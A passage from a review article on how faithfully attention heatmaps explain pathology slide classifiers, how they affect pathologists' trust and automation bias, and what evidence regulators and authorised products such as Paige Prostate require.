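Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested whether high-attention patches raise or lower the risk of death that a model predicts. They trained attention models on breast cancer and melanoma slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, using the UNI encoder. They then took the quarter of slides with the highest predicted risk, removed the 1% of patches with the most attention, and ran the models again.

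Removing the most attended tissue, shown in red, raised the predicted risk on 30 of the 67 high-risk melanoma slides (45%) and 102 of the 256 high-risk breast slides (40%). On these slides, that tissue had been making the prognosis look better. Removing it should have lowered the predicted risk if it were what made these patients high-risk. Among low-risk slides, removal had the opposite of the expected effect much less often, on 10% of melanoma slides and 8% of breast slides.

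Immune cells inside the tumour may partly explain this. Pathologists know they are a good sign, and the models also associated them with lower risk. When the researchers took patches containing these cells from low-risk slides and added them to high-risk slides, the average predicted risk fell from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma and from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer. A model that weighs good signs against bad ones has to attend to both, so these high weights aren't a fault in the model, but it is a mistake to read red as "dangerous".

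The patches found by HIPPO's search always moved the risk in the expected direction. This is much weaker evidence for the search than the 45% and 40% figures are against attention, because the search chose patches for their effect on the prediction, and the researchers then scored it by that same effect on the same slides.

The same caution applies to their test on brain tumours. They trained models to detect mutations in the IDH genes, which help to classify gliomas and indicate prognosis, and examined 38 slides on which the models had missed a mutation. Removing the 20% of patches that the search chose corrected the answer on 76% of these slides, compared with only 16% when they removed the 20% with the most attention. The search was designed to find patches that suppressed the correct answer, so it was certain to have some advantage.

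Two heatmaps can look almost identical and still lead to different conclusions about what caused a mistake. On a typical slide, 70% of the patches chosen by the two methods were the same. On one slide the overlap was 89%, yet removing the search's patches raised the predicted probability of a mutation from 0.24 to 0.93, while removing the most attended patches raised it only to 0.30.

### Limits of a faithful heatmap

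A faithful heatmap shows what a model does, even if the model performs badly. In the 2026 benchmark, the models for predicting TP53 mutations had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.71, so they ranked a slide without the mutation above one with it in roughly a third of comparisons. Even a perfect heatmap of such a model would be a poor guide to where the mutation has altered the tissue.

Using another method instead of attention also doesn't guarantee that the heatmap will reveal a shortcut. In the earlier invented example of blue squares, every tissue patch had evidence of +3 for "tumour", and the real tumour had 86% of the attention. LRP would credit the tumour with 0.86 × 3, or about 2.6 of the slide's score of 3.0, and colour it red, even though removing the tumour would leave the slide's score at 3.0. Single-patch prediction would give every patch the same probability, 0.95, which correctly produces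 a flat map. Patch flipping would score every heatmap of that slide at zero, because the order in which patches are removed makes no difference until all the tissue is gone. A developer who found that all methods scored near zero on positive slides would have reason to suspect a shortcut.

Heatmap methods can also struggle with interactions between patches. Hense and colleagues tested this with the digit task described earlier, in which two consecutive numbers make a set positive. A 2 then supports the answer only if a 1 or a 3 is also present, but single-patch prediction always gives it the same score. Random scores reached 0.54 in this test, while attention reached 0.60 with a transformer, single-patch prediction 0.77 and xMIL-LRP 0.81. Additive models can't easily learn such a rule, and their AUC for the sets was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the transformer. LRP takes the other digits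 into account, but it gives each digit a single score, which can't show that the 1 and the 2 mattered as a pair. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It probably matters little for metastases, which a pathologist can often recognise from one patch, and more for diagnoses that depend on how tissues are arranged.

Heatmaps of every kind also fail to show which feature mattered. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* criticises additive MIL for this, because its maps are exact but still only highlight regions. One remedy is to measure what the highlighted regions contain. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the top tenth of patches by LRP score on HPV-positive slides, counted the types of cell in them, and sorted the slides into groups. In one group, the evidence consisted largely of immune cells inside the tumour, a known sign of the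 virus. In another, it included many immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours are common there, so the model may have recognised the tonsil rather than the infection.

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains a classifier in words instead of a heatmap. The method expresses the slide vector as a combination of a few terms from a list of 989, such as "microcalcification", and calculates how much each term adds to the classifier's score. A language model then turns the results for many slides into a short description. For 11 kinds of tumour with a well-known appearance, the descriptions scored 0.50 out of 1 against reference texts checked by a pathologist, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. This score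 measures agreement with the reference text, much as other tests measure a heatmap's agreement with an outline of the tumour, so a description that correctly reported a classifier's reliance on pen marks would score badly.

### Models that select their own evidence

Some developers build the selection of evidence into training instead of reconstructing it afterwards. *ReaMIL* adds a small network to a transformer that scores each patch from 0 to 1 for how much of it to keep. During training, the classifier processes three versions of every slide: the whole slide, the kept evidence, and everything else. The training objective rewards correct answers on the whole slide and high confidence on the kept evidence. It penalises confidence in the correct answer on the rest, as well as selections that are large or scattered.

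This did not reduce accuracy. The AUC rose slightly on all three tasks, from 0.969 to 0.983 for lung cancer subtypes. However, *ReaMIL* continued training from the finished baseline model, and the extra training may have helped. Reaching 90% confidence took an average of about 8 patches for lung cancer, 16 for breast cancer and 7 for prostate cancer.

Training also made the selected patches necessary for this classifier. On lung slides it kept around 12 of roughly 6,000 patches, or about 0.2%. Without them, it gave the correct subtype a probability of 0.000. With only two subtypes to choose from, it must have been almost certain of the wrong one, even though thousands of patches remained. On most slides, a pathologist could presumably have named the subtype from the remaining tumour. The selection therefore explains the model well but gives a false impression of how much of the slide is informative.

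*ReaMIL* reports these patch counts only for its own model, on the grounds that ordinary classifiers have no selector to rank the patches. Ranking those classifiers' patches by attention and counting them in the same way would show how much the new training helped. The paper also includes no study with pathologists.

Comparisons between such methods are easy to get wrong. Many of the methods select evidence in two stages, first narrowing the slide to a pool of candidate patches and then choosing a few patches from the pool. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 for the whole slide, 0.6 for the pool and 0.6 for the final patches. Comparing the final patches only with the pool would show perfect agreement, even though their probability is 0.3 lower than the whole-slide probability that the pathologist saw.

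*CHARTER* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as *ReaMIL*, measured how often this choice of reference matters. It compared two ways of filtering a slide down to 1,024 candidate patches, either at random or by keeping those with the largest vectors. It then drew 32 patches at random from each pool and counted a draw as a success if its patches gave the same answer as the reference, with nearly the same probability.

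In 4 of 15 comparisons, the better filter depended on whether each filter was judged against the whole slide or against its own pool. With attention pooling and TP53 mutations in lung cancer, the random filter's success rate across patients was 19 percentage points higher against the whole slide, but the other filter's was 19 points higher when each was judged against its own pool. Two comparisons gave the same winner either way, and nine were too close to pick a winner.

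The reversals are partly due to the random choice of the final 32 patches. When Jung and colleagues ranked the candidates by the classifiers' own scores in four lung subtype comparisons, none of the four reversed, although in three the size of the gap still depended on the reference. They have no results for lymph-node metastases. They recommend that researchers state which prediction the evidence should preserve and report how much the filtering has already changed that prediction.

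## How heatmaps affect pathologists' trust and decisions

A heatmap that reflects a model well can still leave a pathologist's diagnosis unchanged or make it worse. An experiment's findings about this effect depend on what it measures. Researchers can ask pathologists what they think of the AI, count how often they follow it, or check whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

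### Stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers usually measure stated trust, the trust people report, by asking clinicians how far they agree with a statement such as "the explanation increased my trust" on a five- or seven-point scale. Such a survey is quick and cheap, partly because nobody has to establish the correct diagnosis for each slide.

Reliance is what people do with the advice. The simplest measure is how often someone who disagreed with the AI ends up giving its answer. For numerical estimates, a common measure is the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stuck on Suggestions*. With $I$ for a person's initial estimate, $A$ for the AI's advice and $F$ for the final estimate,

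$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}.$$

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour, sees that the AI's estimate is 40%, and settles on 30%. The weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist had ignored the AI and 1 if the pathologist had adopted its estimate.

Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. People can fail at this either by giving up a correct judgement for a machine's wrong advice, which is called automation bias, or by keeping a wrong judgement despite right advice. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know the correct answers, include cases the AI gets wrong, and score those separately from the cases it gets right.

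An invented example shows why the three can come apart. A pathologist reads 100 slides alone and gets 80 right, while the AI gets 90 right. They disagree on 20 slides. The AI is right on 15 of these and the pathologist on 5. The pathologist then reads the slides again, either with the AI's answer alone or with its answer and a heatmap:

| | AI's answer alone | Answer and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from wrong to right, of 15 possible | 8 | 12 |
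| Changes from right to wrong, of 5 possible | 1 | 4 |
| Disagreements in which the pathologist followed the AI | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Slides right in the end | 87 | 88 |

Adding the heatmap raises reliance from 45% to 80%, and the pathologist classifies one more slide correctly. But the pathologist now rejects only one of the AI's five wrong suggestions, down from four. Neither overall accuracy nor a trust survey would show this, and accepting the AI's suggestions this readily would do more harm in a hospital where the AI made more mistakes.

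Researchers measure stated trust far more often than appropriate reliance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations from imaging AI. Of these, 33 explicitly measured trust, and 24 of the 33 reported that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two of the six reported a benefit and two reported harm.

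### What pathologists say about explanations

In *The Explainability Paradox*, Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) used a questionnaire and interviews to study how people working in pathology respond to AI explanations. The AI estimated the share of tumour nuclei that stained positive for Ki-67, a protein that marks dividing cells. According to *Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides from Masaryk University, 12 consultants, 6 researchers, 4 trainees and 3 technicians answered the questionnaire.

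Participants saw five kinds of explanation: a heatmap of relevance, importance scores for named features such as colour, typical examples of each class, images altered in ways that would have changed the AI's answer, and markings of where the AI was uncertain.

About 70% of respondents agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, about 10% disagreed and the rest were undecided, according to Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. If the 70% figure is based on all 25 respondents, it represents 17 or 18 people. It may also cover all five kinds of explanation rather than heatmaps alone. The figure measures stated trust, so it doesn't show whether anyone became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

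Evans and colleagues concluded that developers of explanations for medicine face "challenging dilemmas". *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* by Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), a later review that shares several authors with the study, cites it for one of these dilemmas, which is that ambiguous explanations can unintentionally feed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits what one already believes. This is probably the paradox in the Evans study's title. An explanation is supposed to help a pathologist check the AI, but a pathologist can read the expected reason into an ambiguous explanation and trust the AI more as a result.

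Heatmaps are especially open to this because they show where the AI responded but leave the viewer to infer why. A pathologist who sees red over a crowded gland may assume that the AI responded to the gland's shape, although it could have responded to the staining. *Decoding pathology*, another review, also warns that pathologists' expectations can bias how they judge such maps.

Interviews about a different medical task suggest how this happens. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study of 16 physicians and pharmacists who used AI recommendations for prescribing cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they seemed redundant or took too long to read. Others misunderstood them or consulted them only to confirm what they had already decided.

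### Five heatmaps for Gleason grading

Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) tested heatmaps more directly in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?* Their AI assigned Gleason grades, which describe how far the growth pattern of a prostate cancer departs from normal glands. It was trained on regions that a pathologist had labelled, so it was not a multiple instance learning model and had no attention weights to display. The researchers used gradients to make five kinds of heatmap. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ highlight broad areas, while the other three, including integrated gradients, show fine detail.

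All 15 pathologists at one German university hospital took part in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Together they completed 44 evaluations of ten slides, between one and five each. In 27 of the 44 evaluations (61%), they agreed that the heatmaps made the AI more trustworthy, in 29 that the heatmaps were helpful, and in 36 that the heatmaps made the AI easier to understand.

These answers provide little evidence about appropriate reliance. The researchers chose slides that the AI generally graded accurately, so the pathologists had few mistakes to catch. They also didn't record whether a heatmap changed a grade. Manz and colleagues themselves say it remains to be studied whether heatmaps help pathologists detect misclassifications.

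Pathologists preferred Grad-CAM++, which came first in 66% of the rankings. It also scored highest for how well the marked areas matched the regions of interest, with 3.95 out of 5 against 3.30 for the lowest-rated method. That score reflects agreement with what a pathologist expects to see. Integrated gradients drew five negative comments and no positive ones, yet it was among the three most faithful methods in the benchmark of slide classifiers described earlier. The comparison is loose because the benchmark version scored whole patches instead of single pixels, which makes a map much easier to read. Still, the pathologists' ratings did not measure whether a map was faithful.

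This is more worrying because Grad-CAM came second overall in the same study even though one of its maps was inverted by mistake. The tool showed each heatmap in two forms, a general one and a separate one for each grade, and the inverted general Grad-CAM map highlighted the areas that mattered least. Manz and colleagues take Grad-CAM's ranking as a sign that pathologists prefer maps with broad regions.

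It may also mean that the pathologists didn't notice the inversion. They preferred the grade-specific form of Grad-CAM in 33 of 44 answers, so its good ranking could rest on that form. But they also preferred the grade-specific form of Grad-CAM++ in 31 of 44 answers, although neither of its forms was inverted. If they had recognised the inverted map as wrong, the difference between these two counts would probably have been larger. The researchers didn't plan this comparison and the numbers are small, so it is only a hint that experts can accept a misleading map.

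The pathologists also found it hard to separate the AI's grade from the explanation of that grade. Red on the general heatmap meant "important", but they were used to red meaning malignant tissue. Pathologists could easily make the same mistake with an attention heatmap, particularly when the prediction is "normal".

### Trust without understanding

Explanations can raise people's trust in an AI without improving their understanding of it, so higher trust is not necessarily good news. *GANterfactual* compared three explanations of a medical imaging AI among people without medical expertise. One group saw heatmaps made with LIME, which marks whole regions; another saw heatmaps made with LRP; and a third saw counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the AI's answer. The LIME group trusted the AI about as much as the counterfactual group did but understood it significantly less well.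 The LRP group trusted it less than the counterfactual group did. So two heatmaps of the same AI can affect trust differently because of how they look.

Specialists can also overestimate how well they understand AI output. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often did so when assessing six kinds of output.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), participants rated how much each kind of explanation had increased their trust, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. Attributions, which include heatmaps, scored 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. However, attributions have the weaker record on decisions in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, so the explanations that people say increase their trust most may not be the most helpful.

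### When experts follow wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues measured decisions rather than opinions. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the help of an AI. In each round, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

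The experiment tested AI advice, not heatmaps. Participants saw the AI's percentage, the cells it had detected, and a typical tumour cell and a typical normal cell from the image. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), reproduces the screen, which asked for an estimate "knowing the AI predicted 61%". Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the example cells increased trust, but every participant saw them together with the advice, so the effect of the examples alone is unknown.

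The researchers used the actual output of an AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and had substantial errors on the rest. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. Direct DNA sequencing needs that share of tumour cells, and a laboratory that tests a sample with too little tumour may miss a mutation.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% limit alone switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, an expert switched from the wrong side to the correct one with the AI's help, so switching to agree with the AI was more often harmful than helpful. The experts' average error still fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0, because many estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the limit.

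The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right and automation bias was impossible, so it understates the chance that an expert gives in to wrong advice. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the limit for five of the 20 images, for example, the 38 cases would be 27% of the 140 estimates on those images.

However, the AI may not have caused all 38. No group repeated the task without it, and visual estimates of tumour percentage are known to vary widely, so some experts may have changed their minds and agreed with the AI by chance.

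Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it went with larger errors:

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements given up for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Influence of the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
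| Influence of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The errors in the fourth row come from only 19 cases in each column and vary widely, so the difference between them is uncertain. The last two rows come from a statistical model of all 560 estimates, which treats each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. With ten seconds to answer, experts gave the two almost equal weight. Participants also relied on the AI more under time pressure in a separate test that compared each person's reliance with and without the countdown. A countdown on every image differs from the pressure of a full day's caseload, so the effect in a real laboratory could be larger or smaller.

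This pull towards a number someone has seen is called anchoring, and it can produce a wrong decision even when the expert doesn't defer to the AI. Over the whole experiment, the expert's first estimate had an influence of 0.55 on the final estimate, and the AI's had an influence of 0.44. Suppose the true value is 20%, the expert's first estimate is also 20% and the AI's is 40%. Leaving aside the model's constant term, the final estimate would be 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%, a compromise that falls on the wrong side of the limit. Anchoring was weaker when the AI's estimate was worse than the expert's own, but it didn't disappear.

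Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who were more confident when working alone. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI, so confidence in an AI-assisted answer does not reliably show that the expert reached it independently.

Anchoring can also make pathologists agree more when they use an AI, even if the AI is wrong, so their agreement is a poor test of it. *Augmented reality microscopy to bridge trust* describes a shared microscope that overlays an AI's results on the tissue. Eleven pathologists used it to score PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy, in difficult regions of stomach and oesophagus biopsies. Pairs of pathologists agreed on 91% of cases with the AI and 77% without it, and all eleven agreed on 69% with it and 43% without it.

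More consistent scoring is valuable if the AI is right, but pathologists can also become more consistent by following an AI that is wrong. If two pathologists first estimate 10% and 30%, and each moves halfway towards an AI estimate of 50%, they end at 30% and 40%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 to 10 percentage points, whatever the true value is.

### Adding a heatmap to AI advice

None of these pathology experiments compares the same AI advice with and without a heatmap. Researchers in other specialties have made that comparison, and Ud Din and colleagues summarise the results. The 51 studies they reviewed involved 861 clinicians, mostly looking at X-rays and other scans. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because fewer than ten clinicians took part. Gradient-based heatmaps were by far the most common explanation, and attention maps appeared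 in only two studies.

In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Only the first gain was statistically significant. The heatmap's 0.8-point gain amounts to about seven of the 875 readings in each condition. The surgeons saw the three conditions in that order, so even that gain could come from looking at the scans again. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmaps, 31% were changes for the worse.

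Adding coloured heatmaps to an AI's predictions did not make 16 orthopaedists more accurate. A breast cancer study with 28 clinicians compared the AI's output alone with displays that added a map of the tumour's location and then a more detailed map. The clinicians were less accurate with the added detail than with the output alone. They also found the detailed displays harder to understand, and trusted the AI neither more nor less.

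A marked region may help readers who are less expert at the task. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which 223 physicians read chest X-rays with advice, either with or without an annotation showing what the advice referred to. The annotations improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians but did not clearly benefit radiologists. Pathologists reading slides are experts at their task, as the radiologists were, which may be another reason to expect only a small gain from heatmaps.

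These results concern average accuracy, which can hide opposite effects, as in the invented example of 100 slides. Several studies in the review found that explanations made clinicians more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In another, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time whatever kind of explanation they saw, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that the AI had misclassified.

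The largest experiment on this point involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, though the reviewers discuss it without counting it among the 51. Heatmaps, with or without added numerical information, didn't make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor method of computing heatmaps can't explain the failure, and a more faithful method might not have helped.

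The two studies that reported a safety benefit used displays that make the reader compare alternatives, rather than highlighting a region. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. An attention heatmap gives the reader little to compare, because its weights have no sign and can't show evidence against the answer. Both studies were small, and neither shows that this approach would work on tissue slides.

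### What an incomplete attention heatmap might do

In the studies described earlier, pathologists judged many attention heatmaps by eye, but the studies didn't record whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis. The experiments by Evans, Manz and Rosbach didn't use attention heatmaps. We can therefore only infer how a map that leaves out part of the tumour affects a pathologist's decisions, using evidence from other displays and other specialties. Such a map could plausibly do harm in two ways, and it could also do some good.

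A heatmap could make a classifier seem reliable when it reached the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a classifier calls a lymph node positive and the heatmap is red over part of a large metastasis. The pathologist looks at the red area, finds cancer and agrees. The diagnosis is right, but the pathologist has learned to trust a classifier that may depend on something other than the tumour, as the one trained with blue squares did. That trust would cause harm later, on a slide where the shortcut fails.

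In Manz and colleagues' study, pathologists who saw heatmaps beside mostly accurate grades often said that the AI had become more trustworthy. This makes it plausible that heatmaps increase trust, but the researchers did not follow the pathologists to see what they did when the AI later made a mistake.

An incomplete map could also draw attention away from tumour it shows in a cold colour, though this risk is probably small for the main tumour on a slide. In the earlier example of a metastasis 2.3 mm across, the ten hottest patches would form a spot only about 0.2 mm wide if they were adjacent. Someone who measured only the red area would report a micrometastasis instead of a macrometastasis, but a pathologist who looked at the spot would be very unlikely to miss the tumour around it.

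The danger is greater when there is a second, small deposit elsewhere in the node, or when the classifier has overlooked a small tumour, as in the experiments by Kaczmarzyk and colleagues. On such a slide, a busy pathologist who follows the map could look in the wrong place.

Psychologists call it an omission error when a person misses something the machine failed to flag. Rosbach and colleagues counted only the opposite error, in which people adopt the machine's wrong answer. Their participants also judged one small image at a time rather than searching a whole slide. The 7% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a pathologist would overlook tumour that the heatmap doesn't highlight. Pathologists would probably be safer if they searched the slide before seeing the map, since experts who were confident in their own first judgement relied less on the AI, but that is also untested here.

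Finally, an odd-looking map could expose an error. A pathologist might become suspicious of high attention over fat, as researchers did with slide test_066. In a prostate MRI study described by Ud Din and colleagues, ten radiologists trusted the AI less because its heatmaps located lesions poorly.

But distrusting the AI helps only when its answer is wrong, and an odd map is weak evidence of that. Attention is also high on fat in slides that really are normal, and a classifier can correctly detect a large tumour even when its map highlights only a fraction of it. A pathologist who distrusted the AI whenever the map looked strange would reject many right answers. Conversely, the blue-square classifier's maps looked right, so they would have raised no suspicion.

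Clinicians may not use a heatmap as a warning even when it could serve as one. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment that tracked physicians' eye movements while they received AI advice, some of it unsafe. The physicians paid no more attention to the heatmaps when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

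## What evidence clinical use of a heatmap requires

No direct experiment has shown how attention heatmaps change diagnoses, so hospitals and regulators must decide what other evidence to ask for. Some experts would judge a classifier only by its results and would not require explanations.

### Whether to require an explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trusted, more transparent or less biased. They want developers to test models rigorously instead, including on data from other hospitals, and caution against making explainability a requirement.

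*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, a reply by Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), concedes much of this for images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, a doctor recognises the kidney but can't know whether the AI responded to it or to something else in the same place. Explanations of health records are easier to check, because a highlighted glucose value has a clear meaning.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) compares AI to a medical treatment and argues that doctors can appraise how developers built and tested a black-box model the same way they appraise a treatment trial. Cinà and colleagues answer that nobody has to choose between testing and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial.

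Hospitals also can't assume that someone has done the testing. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) counts 146 AI devices for oncology with FDA authorisation. Only four of them analyse tissue, and barely 3% of the 146 cite validation in a trial. These figures support Ghassemi and colleagues' call for more validation and show that current practice falls far short of it.

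The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) asked 37 experts to agree on requirements for AI-based biomarkers, such as software that predicts a mutation from an H&E slide. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, by Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, lists what the panel considered essential: a sound reference standard, good performance, and evidence that the results generalise to other laboratories, scanners and patients. Explainability "may not be mandatory", but the panel recommended experiments to detect shortcuts. For example, developers should check that performance falls when they remove clinically relevant tissue rather than when they alter the background. They should also add stains, blur or text to slides to test whether the model relies on them.

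In the MICCAI group's review, Innani and colleagues take what they call a middle position. They don't consider explainability strictly necessary in every case, but they think it contributes strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new or the stakes are high. In *A Boveri perspective on cancer biomarker testing using artificial intelligence*, Conde, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) also blame slow adoption on a lack of trust. But trust alone is a weak reason to show a heatmap, since heatmaps can raise trust without improving decisions.

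These positions all include a call for validation and differ mainly on what an explanation adds. Even if regulators never require a heatmap, a manufacturer may choose to show one and pathologists may then act on it, so any heatmap on a diagnostic screen needs testing.

### Verifying a heatmap

Innani and colleagues propose three tests. The first, the removal test, checks whether the prediction changes without the highlighted region. They recommend blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue where a developer can't simply delete the patches.

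The second test is whether the model responds to features that pathologists can define, such as dead tissue or a particular arrangement of glands. A method called TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate example patches with the feature from those without it, using their vectors inside the model. It then measures how the model's output changes as a vector moves towards the group with the feature. Unlike a heatmap, this can show that a feature affects the model's output, but experts have to label the examples and often disagree about them.

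The third test is whether the explanation stays consistent across hospitals, scanners and staining methods. Most studies take their test and training slides from the same institution, so they can't show this. Consistency alone is not enough, because a heatmap can be wrong in the same way everywhere.

The review also recommends reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based heatmap, and describing where they disagree. An attention heatmap is neither type, although the review groups attention with gradient methods for convenience.

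The invented blue-square classifier shows why the two methods are useful together. LRP, which the review places in the gradient family, attributes most of the score to the tumour. But removing the tumour doesn't change the score, which shows that the classifier doesn't need it.

Some disagreements between a heatmap and the effect of removing single patches are harmless, because a large metastasis contains so much redundant evidence that removing any one patch may change the classifier's output little. Removing the whole highlighted region at once shows whether the classifier depends on it.

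The evidence required depends on the risk. Innani and colleagues suggest that a visual check may be enough for low-risk uses, while high-risk uses should require several methods and tests across sites. Their example of a low-risk use is screening slides before a pathologist reads them, but this is low-risk only if the pathologist still reads the slides that the software classifies as normal.

They also suggest using slow, more faithful methods during development and showing clinicians only fast maps, such as attention overlays. This is harder to accept, because evidence that an LRP heatmap is faithful doesn't show that the attention heatmap on the screen is too, and the benchmark of methods found large differences between the two. Speed is also a weak reason to show attention maps instead when the classifier works on patch vectors, since LRP then needs only one backward pass. Developers should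 test the heatmap that pathologists will see, with its final colour scale.

### What regulators ask for

The main US rule for software that helps pathologists read slides is *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It lists "image heatmaps" as an example of an output that developers must assess, for instance by measuring how well the device locates regions of interest. Developers must also test the device on several scanners and compare pathologists' accuracy with and without it. The label must state that the device is an aid and that users must still do a complete standard evaluation of the slide.

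This rule covers agreement and usefulness, but it doesn't require testing whether the highlighted tissue caused the prediction. It also doesn't require a separate comparison with and without the heatmap, so a device could pass because its slide-level prediction helps, even if its heatmap adds nothing.

The EU AI Act is more general. Articles 13 and 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override it and stay aware of automation bias. According to Innani and colleagues, the Act also requires manufacturers to disclose training data, intended use and performance in different groups of patients. These requirements do not set a minimum accuracy for a heatmap.

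The review concludes that neither the FDA nor the European CE marking system specifies how much evidence an explanation needs. This is true of evidence for faithfulness, but the US rule does require evidence that a display locates the right tissue.

### What authorised products show

By April 2026 the FDA had authorised only seven algorithms that analyse whole-slide images, according to Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026). One of them is Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer in prostate biopsies and was authorised in September 2021. NICE's *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2021) describes the product's algorithm as multiple instance learning, but the product doesn't show a heatmap.

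According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, the pathologist reviews the whole slide and decides on a diagnosis before activating the software. If the software classifies the slide as suspicious, it marks the single point most likely to be cancer. Otherwise it displays a message that no area of interest is available. The software doesn't measure or grade tumours.

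To test the mark, three pathologists outlined cancer without seeing the software's results. The test included 311 slides with cancer, about half of them with tumours no larger than 0.5 mm. The software classified 302 of these slides as suspicious, but on 8 of them the mark was too far from the outlined cancer. The FDA counted these 8 as misses, which lowered the sensitivity from 97.1% to 94.5%. When technicians scanned 19 cancer slides on three scanners, the mark was in the right place in 53 of 55 usable results.

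In a separate study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, first alone and then with the software. Their average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, with no significant change in specificity. But "defer for more information" counted as a positive answer, and about four fifths of the answers that changed from "no cancer" to positive changed to "defer". The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be substantially smaller, because patients usually have several biopsies. The pathologists also saw the mark and the slide's classification together, so the mark's effect can't be separated from the classification's.

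Ibex's Galen Second Read, which the FDA (2025) cleared in January 2025, shows a heatmap. According to Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, the software re-examines cases that a pathologist has diagnosed as benign and highlights areas likely to contain cancer. CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025) reports a positive predictive value of 99.6% for the heatmap. Positive predictive value is the same as precision, so this figure means that highlighted areas are almost always cancer, but it does not measure how much cancer the heatmap misses.

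The intended uses of both products require the display to point to cancer, but not to explain the classification. Other products don't give a location as their main output. For example, Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* describes software that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. A pathologist can see whether a marked point is cancer, but can't check a ten-year risk by looking at the slide.

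### Directing a pathologist to a place to look

The evidence a heatmap needs depends on what someone concludes from it. For cancer biomarkers, *Beyond XAI* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers match their tests to the specific claim.

If a heatmap is used only to show pathologists where to look, it has to mark tumour often enough to be worth following, including when the tumour is small, without marking too many normal areas. It doesn't also have to be faithful. The Paige study is a good model because it set a maximum distance in advance and counted a wrong location as an error even when the slide was classified correctly. A study with pathologists should then compare giving them the classifier's answer alone with giving them the same answer plus the heatmap.

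In this use, it is acceptable for the heatmap to miss some tumour if the pathologist has already read the whole slide. But an attention heatmap has a hottest area even on a normal slide. Developers can avoid directing pathologists to that area by showing the map only when the classifier's result is positive, as Paige does with its mark.

### Checking why the classifier called a slide positive

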